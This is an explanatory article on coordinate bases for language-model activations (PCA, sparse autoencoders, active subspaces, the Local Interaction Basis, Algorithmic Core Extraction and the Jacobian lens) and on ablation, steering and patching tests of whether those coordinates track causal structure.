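# Coordinate bases for language model activations and tests of whether they track causal structure

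## Activations, directions and what a choice of basis means

A large language model turns text into vectors, which are written as lists of numbers, and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next word. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work inside, want to know what those numbers represent. One obstacle is that many different lists of numbers can describe the same vector equally accurately. A surveyor can record a point on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance along two diagonal roads, and the point stays where it is. Likewise, a vector stays the same under any choice of axes. A choice of axes is called a *basis*, and the numbers it gives are called *coordinates*.

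Some bases may correspond to the quantities the model uses to compute its answers, while others are only a way to write the activations down. The candidates include individual neurons, the directions along which the model's activation vectors vary most, dictionaries of directions that a second network learns, and directions computed from the model's derivatives. A basis tracks causal structure if changing one of its coordinates changes the model's behaviour in the way that the coordinate's supposed meaning predicts.

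### From a prompt to a prediction

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues it with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but unless the model has memorized the whole sentence, it must compute something that serves the same function as "spider" before it answers. This is called an *intermediate concept*, and much of the interest in new bases comes from the hope of finding a coordinate that represents it.

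The model is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. From then on, every layer takes its input from the vector at each token position and adds its output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the *residual stream* and described it as a communication channel between layers. Its value after layer ℓ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in effect as

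h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector from the lookup, and the other terms are the outputs of the two kinds of layer.

Attention layers move information between positions. An attention head compares the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions, gives each a weight, and adds a linearly transformed weighted sum of them to the current vector. In the example, the vector at the final token initially encodes little more than the identity of the word "is", so attention has to bring in any information about legs or webs that bears on the answer.

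Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, computing W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ expands the vector h, typically to four times its width. The function σ then acts on each entry separately, and W₂ maps the result back to the width of the stream. The simplest σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A *neuron* is one entry of the output of σ, before W₂ mixes the entries. Many recent models use a gated variant, which multiplies two expanded vectors entry by entry.

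After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a *logit*, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Each logit is the dot product of the vector and that token's row, so at the end of the network each row is a direction labelled with a known token, such as "8". The middle layers have no matrix that labels their directions in this way.

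### Bases and frames

A basis of a d-dimensional space is a set of d directions such that each vector can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. In the standard basis, with axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (3, 1) has coordinates 3 and 1. Turning both axes 45 degrees counterclockwise changes the coordinates to about 2.83 and −1.41, but the vector itself stays the same, as does its length of √10. A matrix Q that converts coordinates between two sets of perpendicular unit axes is *orthogonal*, which means that QᵀQ = I, and it preserves every length and angle. The literature loosely calls all such matrices rotations, although some also reflect.

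The axes of a basis need not be perpendicular. In the basis made of (1, 0) and (1, 1), the vector (3, 1) is twice the first direction plus once the second, so its coordinate on (1, 0) is 2, while its dot product with (1, 0) is 3. Either number can reasonably measure how much of the direction (1, 0) the vector contains, but the coordinate also depends on which other directions are in the basis. Concept directions in real models are rarely perpendicular, so this ambiguity arises in practice.

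A *frame*, as used here, has more directions than dimensions (the fuller term is *overcomplete frame*), so an activation can be written as a mixture of those directions in more than one way. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for example, (3, 1) equals 3(1, 0) + (0, 1), but also 2(1, 0) + (1, 1) and infinitely many other mixtures. A further rule has to select one, so coordinates in a frame depend on that rule as well as on the activation. The usual rule is to use the fewest directions (sparsity), and some methods also forbid negative amounts. Both mixtures above use two directions in positive amounts, so even the two rules together don't determine which one to use.

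### What a rotation leaves unchanged

Every layer enters and leaves the residual stream through a matrix multiplication. Elhage and colleagues concluded that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to match, and get the same model. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved an exact version of this. In their notation, where vectors are rows, the steps are short:

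1. Multiply the embedding matrix by an orthogonal matrix Q, so that the stream holds xQ in place of x.
2. Replace each matrix W_in that takes its input from the stream with QᵀW_in. Since (xQ)(QᵀW_in) = xW_in, every attention head and every neuron receives exactly the numbers it received before.
3. Replace each matrix W_out that adds to the stream with W_outQ, so that new contributions arrive in the rotated coordinates.
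4. Multiply the unembedding by Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation. The logits are identical.

Transformers normalise the stream before each layer takes its input, which restricts the choice of basis. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation preserves length, so it can come before or after the division with the same result. But many models also multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, and the older LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates as well. Both operations depend on the standard axes. Ashkboos and colleagues first fold them into the neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves the model's function unchanged. The stream can then be rotated, but not stretched along its axes, because stretching changes lengths and so gives a different result before the division than after it.

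The theorem holds up in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied a random rotation into every matrix of a 200-million-parameter model, and its prediction loss barely changed. Using a different random seed at the start of training made a much larger difference. The architecture therefore gives no special standing to, say, the 417th number in the residual stream, and any claim about what that number means needs other evidence.

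Neurons, by contrast, cannot be rotated freely, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, applying ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In general, no adjustment of the weights on either side of σ can remove this difference. Reordering the neurons does not cause this problem, because an elementwise function does not depend on the order of its inputs, a fact that *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses in a proof. A *privileged basis* is one that the architecture or the training singles out in some such way, and the neurons of an MLP layer are the standard example. Privilege means only that the network's arithmetic treats these axes differently from the directions between them, which does not by itself make a neuron interpretable.

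Training can favour particular axes even when the architecture does not. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 of these outlier dimensions out of 1,280. Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic for heavy tails that should be about 3 if the axes are arbitrary. The kurtosis was far higher than 3, but fell to 3 when they expressed the same vectors in a random basis. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that favours no axes did not remove the outliers, so they suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam rescales each parameter's update using a running record of that parameter's gradients, so it depends on the axes in which the weights are stored.

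Caples and Neuhaus tested the suspicion by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. With Adam, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes, it stayed near zero, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Adam is therefore probably the cause of high kurtosis in large models too, but one clean experiment on a very small model trained on children's stories doesn't settle the question. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) adds theoretical support by showing that, in a simplified model made of two multiplied matrices, gradient descent and the newer optimizer Muon preserve the rotational symmetry while Adam breaks it.

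The outliers look like a side effect, since Elhage and colleagues also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these models had no outliers in the stream but performed as well as the ordinary one. A coordinate's unusual size is therefore poor evidence that it is unusually meaningful. The axes may still matter to Adam somewhere in the network, since Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trains transformers less well after random rotations of the parameter space.

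### More features than dimensions

The *superposition hypothesis* holds that the stream has many more than d meaningful directions, so no set of d axes could include them all. On this view, a model represents each feature (a reusable piece of information, such as "this is about spiders") as a direction, and these directions are nearly at right angles to each other.

For example, a plane can represent three features using unit directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and discarding negative values recovers the correct strengths. If two features are present, each with strength 1, their dot products are ½ and the third is −1, which still identifies the pair, but at half strength. If all three are present with strength 1, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. Superposition therefore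 loses little information when features are sparse, meaning that few occur at once, but fails when many do.

The residual stream has few dimensions for the number of neurons that use it. Elhage and colleagues calculated that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions have already written to it, and the same number have yet to read from it. Superposition would also explain *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, but it is not the only explanation. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, and they cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

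*Principal component analysis* (PCA) is the oldest way of choosing directions from data. It averages xxᵀ over many activations x, usually after subtracting the mean activation, and takes the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix C. These directions are perpendicular and ordered by variation. The first captures as much of the spread as any single direction can, the second captures as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. Keeping the first k gives the most accurate k-dimensional approximation of the activations. PCA yields a true basis, but no more than d directions, so it cannot give each feature its own direction when more than d features are in superposition. It also ignores what later layers do with the activations, so how much a direction varies need not match how much it affects the output. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language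 Models*, applied errors of equal size in different directions to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and the effect on its predictions varied with the direction. When they shrank the instruction-tuned model's residual stream by 30 per cent, dropping the directions of least variation changed its output probabilities by a KL divergence of 1.58. Also taking the output's sensitivity into account reduced this to 0.94.

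A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes superposition at its word and learns a frame. It is a small network trained on a model's activations. An encoder computes z = σ(W_in h + b), a list several times longer than h, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions with the entries of z as amounts. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of z,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

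where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The penalty drives most entries of z to zero. Other versions drop it and simply keep the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150. Many of the resulting directions respond to a single recognisable theme, which is why SAEs became popular. Yet nothing in the objective refers to the model's output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods, accordingly class SAEs as correlational: they propose units, and it takes a separate experiment to find out whether the model computes with them.

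### The Jacobian

Derivatives offer a way to bring the later layers in. The *Jacobian* of a computation is the matrix of its first derivatives, and it gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and a later layer computes the pair (xy, x + 2y). The derivatives of xy are y and x; those of x + 2y are 1 and 2. At the point x = 3, y = 1, the Jacobian is therefore

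| | small change in x | small change in y |
|---|---|---|
| effect on xy | 1 | 3 |
| effect on x + 2y | 1 | 2 |

Raising y by 0.1 raises the first output by 0.3 and the second by 0.2. Each row of the matrix shows how one later coordinate depends on the earlier ones, and each column shows how changing one earlier coordinate affects the later ones. Between two layers of a transformer with a 4,000-dimensional residual stream, the matrix has 16 million entries.

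The toy case shows two limits of the Jacobian. First, it depends on the input. At x = 1, y = 3 its first row is (3, 1) instead of (1, 3), so anyone who wants a single matrix for a whole model has to choose how to average over inputs. Second, it is a local approximation. Raising both coordinates by 1 from the starting point increases xy by 5, from 3 to 8, but the Jacobian predicts an increase of 4. The error can be much larger. Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head which already puts nearly all its weight on one token has almost no gradient there, because a small change barely shifts its attention. A method that ranks by derivatives would rate the comparison behind that choice as unimportant even if the answer depends on it.

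### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers test a coordinate in any basis by changing its value partway through a computation and letting the remaining layers run. There are three main ways to do this.

*Ablation* removes the coordinate by setting it either to zero or to its average over many inputs. For a unit direction v, replacing h with h − (v·h)v sets the component along v to zero. The average is often the better choice because it removes only the variation between inputs, whereas zero may be a value that the later layers don't normally receive.

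*Steering* adds to the coordinate: h becomes h + αv, with the number α controlling the strength.

*Patching* replaces an activation, or one coordinate of it, with the value it takes on a different input. For example, one could run the model on a prompt about the number of legs on an ant, record a coordinate, and insert that value while the model processes the prompt about webs. A *coordinate swap* exchanges the activation's coordinates on two concept directions, such as "spider" and "ant", and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Unlike patching, it doesn't require running the model on a second input.

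Mueller and colleagues measure the result of the intervention with the *indirect effect*, a quantity from causal statistics. It is the value of an output measure m in the normal run minus its value after the intervention. For example, m could be the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6".

### Three standards of causal relevance

The phrase "this coordinate represents spider" can make claims of very different strength. It helps to separate three.

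At its weakest, it means that the coordinate is *decodable*, i.e. someone who knows its value can tell whether the prompt is about a spider. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Probes also don't help in choosing a basis for the stream, because a linear probe trained on the whole vector can reach the same accuracy after any rotation if its weights are rotated too.

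A stronger claim is that the coordinate *affects the output*, so that ablating, steering or patching it changes the answer. Decodability doesn't guarantee this, as an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, and inspected its middle layers with the Jacobian lens, a readout that lists the words an activation tends to promote. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked near the top whatever the task. They then swapped the coordinates for Spanish and French. When asked to name the language, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. The pattern was consistent across passages,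 though the experiment used only eight. The same coordinate was readable in all four tasks but affected the output in only two, so a claim of causal relevance needs to be tied to a specific task.

The third and strongest claim is that a coordinate *plays the role of a named variable in an algorithm*. For the example prompt, the algorithm would have two steps: identify the animal from the description, then look up its number of legs. If a coordinate is the "animal" variable, giving it the value for an ant should produce "6", giving it the value for a bird should produce "2", and if the question is about wings, the answer should also follow the new animal. An effect on the output is not enough to establish this, because a strong enough push in many directions will change an answer. In the Anthropic paper, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the top answer from "8" to "6". That result meets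 the second standard and is what the third would predict, but the same change could occur if the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8". Distinguishing these explanations requires testing many values and many questions against predictions written down beforehand. *Interchange interventions* do this by patching a coordinate from one input to another and comparing the output with what a stated causal model predicts.

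## How gradients and Jacobians are turned into coordinates

A Jacobian describes the model at a single input, so it does not by itself give a basis for the whole model. To get one, a researcher must choose which later quantity to differentiate and how to combine the derivatives from many inputs. Derivatives also don't measure how much the activations vary. Accounting for this variation can reverse a ranking, even with only two activations.

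### A two-coordinate example

Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, which vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A later layer computes y = 0.1·h₁ + 2·h₂.

| | h₁ | h₂ | which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard deviation | 10 | 1 | h₁, by a factor of 10 |
| gradient of y | 0.1 | 2 | h₂, by a factor of 20 |
| standard deviation × gradient | 1 | 2 | h₂, by a factor of 2 |

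PCA ranks h₁ first because it varies more. The gradient ranks h₂ first because moving h₂ changes y 20 times as much as moving h₁ by the same amount. But h₂ rarely moves as far as h₁ does. Multiplying each gradient by the coordinate's standard deviation gives the typical size of that coordinate's contribution to y, which is only twice as large for h₂ as for h₁. The ranking also depends on the measure of spread: multiplying by the variance instead would give 10 for h₁ and 2 for h₂, putting h₁ first again.

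The PCA and gradient rankings depend on the units of each variable, but the ranking by standard deviation times gradient does not. If the model stored h₁ in units ten times as large, its standard deviation would fall to 1 and its gradient would rise to 1. PCA would then rank h₁ and h₂ equally, and h₂'s gradient would be 2 times h₁'s instead of 20 times. The product would still be 1 for h₁ and 2 for h₂.

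### Active subspaces

The oldest of the gradient-based constructions comes from engineering, where a simulation may have hundreds of inputs and each run is expensive. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) took the name from a doctoral thesis by Russi, who had applied the idea to chemical kinetics. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, set out the method for a function f with a single output. Its central object is the gradient second-moment matrix

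M = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]

where the average runs over the inputs. For a unit eigenvector w of M, the eigenvalue is E[(∇f·w)²], the mean squared rate at which f changes along w. If the eigenvalue is zero, f is constant in that direction. The top n eigenvectors span the *active subspace*, and the dot products of an input with them are its new coordinates. The recipe has four steps:

1. Draw N inputs at random.
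2. Compute the gradient of f at each.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the resulting matrices.
4. Take the eigenvectors, largest eigenvalue first.

This is PCA applied to gradients instead of activations, without subtracting the mean, so *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026) describes M as an uncentred covariance. In the two-coordinate example, the gradient is (0.1, 2) everywhere, so subtracting the mean would leave nothing to analyse. Without the subtraction, M has one non-zero eigenvalue, 4.01, and its eigenvector (0.05, 1.00) is very close to, but not exactly, the h₂ direction. Constantine and Gleich point out that a single gradient is enough to find this direction for any function that depends on one linear combination of its inputs, such as this one.

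For a layer with many outputs, one replaces ∇f ∇fᵀ with JᵀJ, which sums the same matrix over all the outputs. The result also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Constantine and Gleich assume that every input has the same range, but raw activations don't satisfy this. Rescaling h₁ and h₂ to equal spread would change the gradient from (0.1, 2) to (1, 2). On raw activations, the method therefore finds the directions in which a push of fixed size has the most effect, whether or not the model's activations ever move that far.

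This takes a modest amount of computation. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient of one output with respect to every activation in a single backward pass. *Dimension reduction in MHD power generation models* (2016), a paper on magnetohydrodynamic generators, gives a rule of thumb that estimating the first k eigenvectors in m dimensions takes α·k·log(m) gradients, with α between 2 and 10. Ten eigenvectors in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream would therefore take roughly 170 to 830 gradients. The paper also suggests choosing n, the number of eigenvectors to keep, at the largest gap between successive eigenvalues. The theorem behind the rule requires more samples as the maximum gradient size increases, so a model with very large gradients on a few inputs could need far more.

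Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) found this kind of unevenness in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. Their transformer condenses each event in the IceCube neutrino detector into 256 numbers, from which a small output network, or head, predicts the neutrino's direction. They computed the head's Jacobian for every event and combined them. One axis accounted for 98 per cent of the total sensitivity, and the axes from two separate sets of events differed by only 5.6 degrees. But for the median event, this axis captured 0 per cent of that event's own sensitivity. The head barely responded to small changes in the 256 numbers on most events, so a sensitive minority determined the combined result. For a second head, which predicts the size of the error, the leading axis held 78 per cent of the total and 77 per cent for the median event.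 The combined spectrum alone would have wrongly suggested that the direction head had the stronger shared axis.

### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) deals with the scaling problem by rescaling the activations before differentiating. The method is meant to find a basis in which each coordinate of one layer affects only a few coordinates of the next, so that a person could trace the computation as a graph. It assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is therefore a true basis and cannot represent features in superposition.

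The method needs a model in which each layer depends only on the one before. In a transformer, the residual stream runs alongside the attention and MLP layers, so Bushnaq and colleagues join the parallel activations into one vector. They add a constant coordinate to absorb the bias terms. Layer normalisation divides every coordinate by a quantity that depends on all of them, which would connect every coordinate to every other, so they make that quantity a separate feature and leave it out of the change of basis.

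They then work backwards from the last layer. For the activations f of each layer:

1. Subtract the mean and rotate to the principal components.
2. Drop the directions with practically no variance, and divide each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation. This is called *whitening*, and it leaves every direction with a variance of 1.
3. For every data point, compute the Jacobian J of the next layer's LIB coordinates with respect to the whitened ones, and average JᵀJ to get M.
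4. Rotate to the eigenvectors of M, drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and multiply each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.

As a formula,

f̂ = Λ^½ V D^(−½) U (f − f̄)

where U and D contain the principal components and their variances, and V and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of M. The last layer has no successor, so it simply keeps its principal components without rescaling.

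M is the matrix from active subspaces, but computed in whitened coordinates with the next layer as the output. In the two-coordinate example, whitening turns y into h̃₁ + 2h̃₂, so M has one non-zero eigenvalue, 5, with eigenvector (1, 2)/√5. After the scaling in step 4, the LIB coordinate is exactly y. Step 4 also drops the perpendicular direction in whitened coordinates, which has no effect on y.

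In real layers, a direction with a weak effect stays in the basis with a small scale, because the thresholds for dropping directions are close to zero. Singular vectors give the sparsest interactions for any single data point. Bushnaq and colleagues guess that this also holds for the basis computed from the whole dataset, but they have no proof.

#### The interaction graph

To measure how strongly coordinate j in one layer affects coordinate i in the next, Bushnaq and colleagues use *integrated gradients*:

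A_ij = f_j ∫₀¹ (∂F_i/∂z_j)(αf) dα

Here F is the computation between the two layers. The formula averages the derivative along a straight line from zero to the activation, then multiplies by the coordinate's value. The function xy at x = 3, y = 1, where it equals 3, shows why averaging helps. Multiplying each input by its derivative at that point gives 3 for each input, for a total of 6. The average derivatives along the line are half as large, so each input gets 1.5 and the total is 3, which matches the function's value.

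The weight of each edge in the graph is the root mean square of A_ij over the data, so positive and negative influences don't cancel. To see how sparse the graph is, the researchers delete edges, smallest first, until performance drops below a chosen level. They then use a clustering algorithm to look for modules, which are groups of coordinates that interact mostly with each other.

The Jacobians take the most computation, because attention makes each position in the next layer depend on every earlier position, so a text of T tokens has on the order of T² blocks of derivatives. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid computing these blocks separately by multiplying each position's output by a random sign, adding the results, and differentiating the sum. When they square this derivative, the cross terms between positions have random signs and average out. One set of signs per text was enough, since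 computing time is better used on more text than on more signs. For GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers, they ran the PCA on 51 million tokens and computed the Jacobians on 512,000, which took about 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. A variant that differentiates the final layer instead of the next one gave similar results but took more computation. LIB improved on PCA in small networks but brought no substantial gain in language models.

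### Algorithmic Core Extraction

LIB re-describes whole layers. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, has a narrower aim: to find the few directions that a model needs for one task. The researcher first expresses the task as a function of the hidden state. For subject–verb agreement, Schiffman used the logits of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was". Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE) then proceeds as follows:

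1. Record the activations on N prompts, subtract their mean, and stack them as the rows of a matrix H.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the K task outputs at each prompt and stack these as the rows of J.
3. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ, which ranks the patterns in HJᵀ by strength.
4. Map the r strongest patterns back into activation space. The core is the span of HᵀU_r, and P is the orthogonal projection onto it.
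5. Run the model with only the core (Ph) and with the core removed (h − Ph).

Each entry of HJᵀ is the dot product of one prompt's activation with a gradient from the same or another prompt. It is a first-order estimate of how much the output at the second prompt would change if one added the first prompt's deviation from the mean to the second prompt's activation. A direction therefore ranks high only if activations vary along it and the output responds to it. Schiffman took the idea from balanced truncation, a method in control theory that simplifies a system by keeping the states that inputs can strongly excite and that outputs depend on.

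HJᵀ can be very large, so the implementation instead factors HᵀH as LLᵀ and JᵀJ as ΓΓᵀ, then takes the SVD of LᵀΓ, which is only as large as the hidden dimension. The core is the span of LU_r.

PCA is the special case in which the output is equally sensitive in every direction. Then JᵀJ = cI for some number c, and

(HJᵀ)(HJᵀ)ᵀ = H JᵀJ Hᵀ = c HHᵀ

The columns of U are then the left singular vectors of H, and Hᵀ maps them to the principal components. Schiffman derives a second special case for tasks with two classes. If the readout is the best least-squares linear fit to the class labels, its gradient is w = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy. ACE multiplies this gradient by HᵀH, which cancels the inverse and leaves Hᵀy. This vector is proportional to the difference between the two classes' mean activations, which researchers often use to steer models.

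In the two-coordinate example, the same multiplication changes which coordinate dominates. L has diagonal entries 10 and 1, so the SVD is applied to (10 × 0.1, 1 × 2) = (1, 2), where the h₂ entry is twice the h₁ entry. Mapping back multiplies by L again and gives (10, 2). Normalised, the core direction is (0.98, 0.20), which is mostly h₁, whereas the gradient direction was (0.05, 1.00), which is mostly h₂.

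The gradient is the direction in which a push of a given size changes y most. The ACE direction is the one along which activations tend to differ when y differs. For inputs whose y is higher by 1, h₁ is higher by 2 on average and h₂ by 0.4. Removing the component along (10, 2) leaves an output that has zero correlation with the original y, but keeping only that component gives an output whose correlation with y is just 0.47. So even in a linear model, a core that ACE ranks first may pass the removal test and do poorly when it is the only component kept. Schiffman treats success on both tests as an empirical property of the models, not something the construction guarantees.

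LIB uses the same two directions. It computes its coordinate with the gradient, as 0.1·h₁ + 2·h₂, but changing that coordinate while holding the dropped one fixed moves the activation along (10, 2). Keeping only the single LIB coordinate therefore reproduces y exactly. ACE uses (10, 2) both to compute its coordinate and to move the activation.

The number of directions, r, is either the number of singular values before a large gap or the number needed to account for a set share of the total (99.9 per cent in one experiment). For some tasks, Schiffman chose r by ablation instead. If the map from activations to task outputs is linear, the core can't have more dimensions than there are independent outputs, but with non-linear layers in between, each prompt can add a new direction. The method needs K backward passes per prompt. For agreement, K is 1, and Schiffman used 600 prompts, although the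 axis in GPT-2 small had settled after 64.

### The Jacobian lens

None of these methods says what a direction means. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) attaches a word to each of its directions by differentiating towards the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper behind the "spider" example. For each layer ℓ they compute one matrix,

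J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream at the end of the network at the same or a later position t′. The average runs over both positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. The readout is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

In effect, J_ℓ replaces all the remaining layers. The model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U then turn its output into a ranking of the whole vocabulary.

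Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a *J-lens vector*, a direction in layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. Adding a small multiple of the "spider" vector to the activation raises the logit of "spider" at the current position or later ones, on average over many contexts. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation. If y in the two-coordinate example were a token's logit, that token's J-lens vector would be the gradient (0.1, 2). J_ℓ averages the derivatives, whereas M averages their squares, so effects that have opposite signs in different contexts cancel in J_ℓ.

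Computing J_ℓ takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream for every sequence. A 4,096-dimensional model would need about four million passes for 1,000 sequences, though each pass covers all layers and many can run in parallel. Each pass starts from every position at once, so it returns a sum over later positions rather than an average. Because all sequences have the same length, this changes J_ℓ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. Once the matrices are computed, the readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that even ten sequences gave a lens that beat the two older readouts on their tests.

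#### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The older of these readouts, the *logit lens*, applies the unembedding directly to a middle-layer vector h, giving softmax(W_U norm(h)). This is the J-lens with J_ℓ = I. The residual stream partly justifies this approximation. At any one position, the final vector is the middle-layer vector plus everything that later layers add, so its Jacobian is the identity plus the derivative of those additions. The logit lens keeps only the identity. The approximation is good near the end of the network, where little remains to be added, and worse in earlier layers.

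The *tuned lens* fits a correction for each layer. It computes softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)), with the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ trained so that the result matches the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. Training does not try to match any derivative of the model's later layers. The fitted map can therefore use features of a middle layer's activations that correlate with the final output, even if the later layers do not use them.

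In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The J-lens vectors were nearly at right angles to both. At these depths, the tuned lens's better predictions came almost entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. Over the next fifth or so of the network, the similarity between J-lens and logit-lens vectors rose from near zero to about 0.7. By the last few layers, the vectors from all three lenses pointed in nearly the same direction.

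#### Design choices

The formula for J_ℓ leaves several decisions open, the most basic being where to stop differentiating. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes filled the readout with noise. They suspect that this layer mostly adjusts next-token probabilities.

An ordinary derivative partly captures how a small change to an activation alters the attention patterns of later heads. The *frozen* variant omits this effect by blocking gradients through the attention patterns, so only the information that the heads move can change. In some tests, ablating directions computed with the frozen variant had a larger effect than ablating those from the ordinary derivative.

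The choice of positions also changes what the average measures. Restricting it to t′ = t gives the effect on the current prediction and comes closest to the logit lens, while restricting it to t′ > t keeps only the effect on later positions. Because some Jacobians are far larger than others, the researchers also tried using medians instead of means and leaving out extreme positions and prompts. The lens worked about equally well under most of these choices, but they tested them on only one model.

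### J-space and its coordinates

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors form a frame. Together they typically span the entire stream, so any activation is some combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues define a smaller set, the *J-space*, as all activations that can be built from at most k of these vectors with non-negative coefficients, where k is usually no more than 25.

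For k = 1, the J-space is a set of rays from the origin, one for each token. For k = 2, it also includes the flat wedge between each pair of rays. In general, it is a union of k-dimensional cones, one for each choice of k tokens. Despite its name, it is not a subspace, because the sum of two of its points may require up to 2k vectors and the negative of a point usually lies outside it.

The *J-space component* of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space. Finding it exactly would require checking every set of k tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues use an approximation called gradient pursuit. It starts with the J-lens vector that has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts a suitable amount of it, and finds the vector that best matches what is left. After each addition it readjusts the amounts of all the vectors chosen so far. The final amounts are the activation's J-space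 coordinates. The J-space component never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the activations' variance, so it would be a minor part of the stream if judged by variance, as in PCA.

These coordinates can differ from the lens's own scores. If "spider" and "spiders" have similar vectors, an activation along one of them has a large dot product with both, but gradient pursuit may need only one. A coordinate swap uses yet another kind. For two tokens with J-lens vectors v_s and v_t, let V be the matrix with these as its columns. The coordinates are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the combination of the two vectors closest to h. The new activation is

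h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two entries of c. With the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), for instance, the activation (3, 1) has coordinates 2 and 1. Exchanging them gives 1·(1, 0) + 2·(1, 1) = (3, 2).

#### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has no vector for a word such as "photosynthesis", which the tokenizer splits into pieces. For such words Gurnee and colleagues built a *template lens* that uses no derivatives. They had Claude write passages for which a given word was the natural next word, and averaged the activations at the end of those passages to get μ_w. The word's direction is

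t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ is the average for the other words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable. They did this for about 12,700 common words, at a cost of a few hundred forward passes each.

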